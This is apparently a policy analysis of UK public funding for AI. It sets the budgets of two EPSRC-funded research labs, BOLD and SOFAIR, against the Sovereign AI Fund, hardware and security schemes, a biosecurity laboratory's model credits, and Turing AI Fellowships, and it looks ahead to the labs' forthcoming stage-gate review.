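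The Treasury added £60 million to the Sovereign AI Fund, the same amount the government has offered the two labs combined for six years. The addition brings the fund to £560 million, more than nine times the labs' total. In March, EPSRC offered £40 million to a single winner. Raising each lab's funding to that level would have cost the Treasury another £20 million, a third of what it added to the fund.

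Including June's hardware plan widens the gap further. That plan, the enlarged fund, the October security programmes and the two labs add up to about £2.1 billion, of which the labs receive less than 3%. The comparison is rough because the schemes run for different periods, and it leaves out the rest of UKRI's spending on AI. One would also expect a low share, since a supercomputer costs far more than a team of researchers. Still, the share suggests that ministers see the labs as a small addition to a policy centred on hardware, investment and security.

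More investment in start-ups could also make the public supercomputers busier. If the Sovereign AI fund spent the extra £60 million on six companies at its advertised maximum of £10 million each, they could receive up to 6 million GPU hours between them, as much as both labs have for their first 18 months, assuming SOFAIR received the same allowance as BOLD. With smaller investments, the fund could support many more companies and promise far more hours. British start-ups may one day use the labs' discoveries, but researchers may have to wait longer for computing time.

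The Treasury went further than Narayan on dependence. It promised that the investment would cut "UK dependence on other countries" and ensure that Britain was not "reliant on technologies developed elsewhere". Narayan, quoted in the same announcement, said only that the country could not afford to rely "entirely" on technology built overseas, which is close to the position he had taken since March. Keeping the Treasury's promise would require Britain to replace most of the AI it uses, and £700 million could not pay for that.

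The biosecurity laboratory shows how far the policy is from the Treasury's wording. OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice the laboratory's public funding and more than three times the labs' combined grants. The government called this a vote of confidence in British talent. It may also be an excellent deal, because biologists need the best models available and no British model is comparable. But the credits are useful only while the models are available, and another order like the one in June could stop the laboratory from using the newest ones.

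Researchers did get some separate support on 16 November, when UKRI announced more than £39 million for 20 Turing AI Fellows, an average of nearly £2 million each. The total was almost as much as the government had first offered for the lab. Three of the fellows hold fellowships meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain. The other 17 are experts in other subjects who will use AI in their own work, such as improving neutrino measurements or reading more than a million handwritten wills. EPSRC runs both schemes, and Deane said the fellows would "push the boundaries of AI itself" as well as apply it. Most of the fellows will focus on applications, however, so the two labs remain unusual in having a whole team work on the basic design of AI.

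### The review

EPSRC's March timetable for the stage gate set a deadline of around November 2026 for a full proposal and the start of February 2027 for a decision. In June, UKRI still planned to hold the assessment in the autumn, although by then it had two labs to consider. If EPSRC has kept to those dates, it already has both proposals and the labs will get decisions in about two months.

The labs had less time to prepare than the six months planned in the call. The government did not name them until late June, so a November deadline would leave them four or five months, including the summer holidays, to hire people, find partners and write a five-year plan.

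EPSRC could give them longer. A lab that began its 18-month grant in July 2026 would have money until the end of 2027, so a decision in April or May would still give its staff the six months' notice EPSRC considered the minimum. A delay would do more harm to recruitment, since BOLD has been trying to attract senior researchers with 12-month contracts.

Because there are two labs, the panel can reject one and still leave the government with a lab, which makes the threat of rejection more credible. Rejecting a single lab would have ended the whole programme, and few reviewers would want to do that after six months. The panel can also compare the two labs' progress, though a fair comparison will be difficult because their research is so different.

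Both labs will probably pass the review. The panel will mostly be judging teams and plans that EPSRC approved earlier in the year, and ministers have little reason to close a lab they have just announced. A smaller award, or one with conditions on partners and computing, seems more likely than outright rejection. If one lab failed, about £22 million would be left over. The March call has no rule on whether the other lab would receive it, because EPSRC had expected to fund only one.
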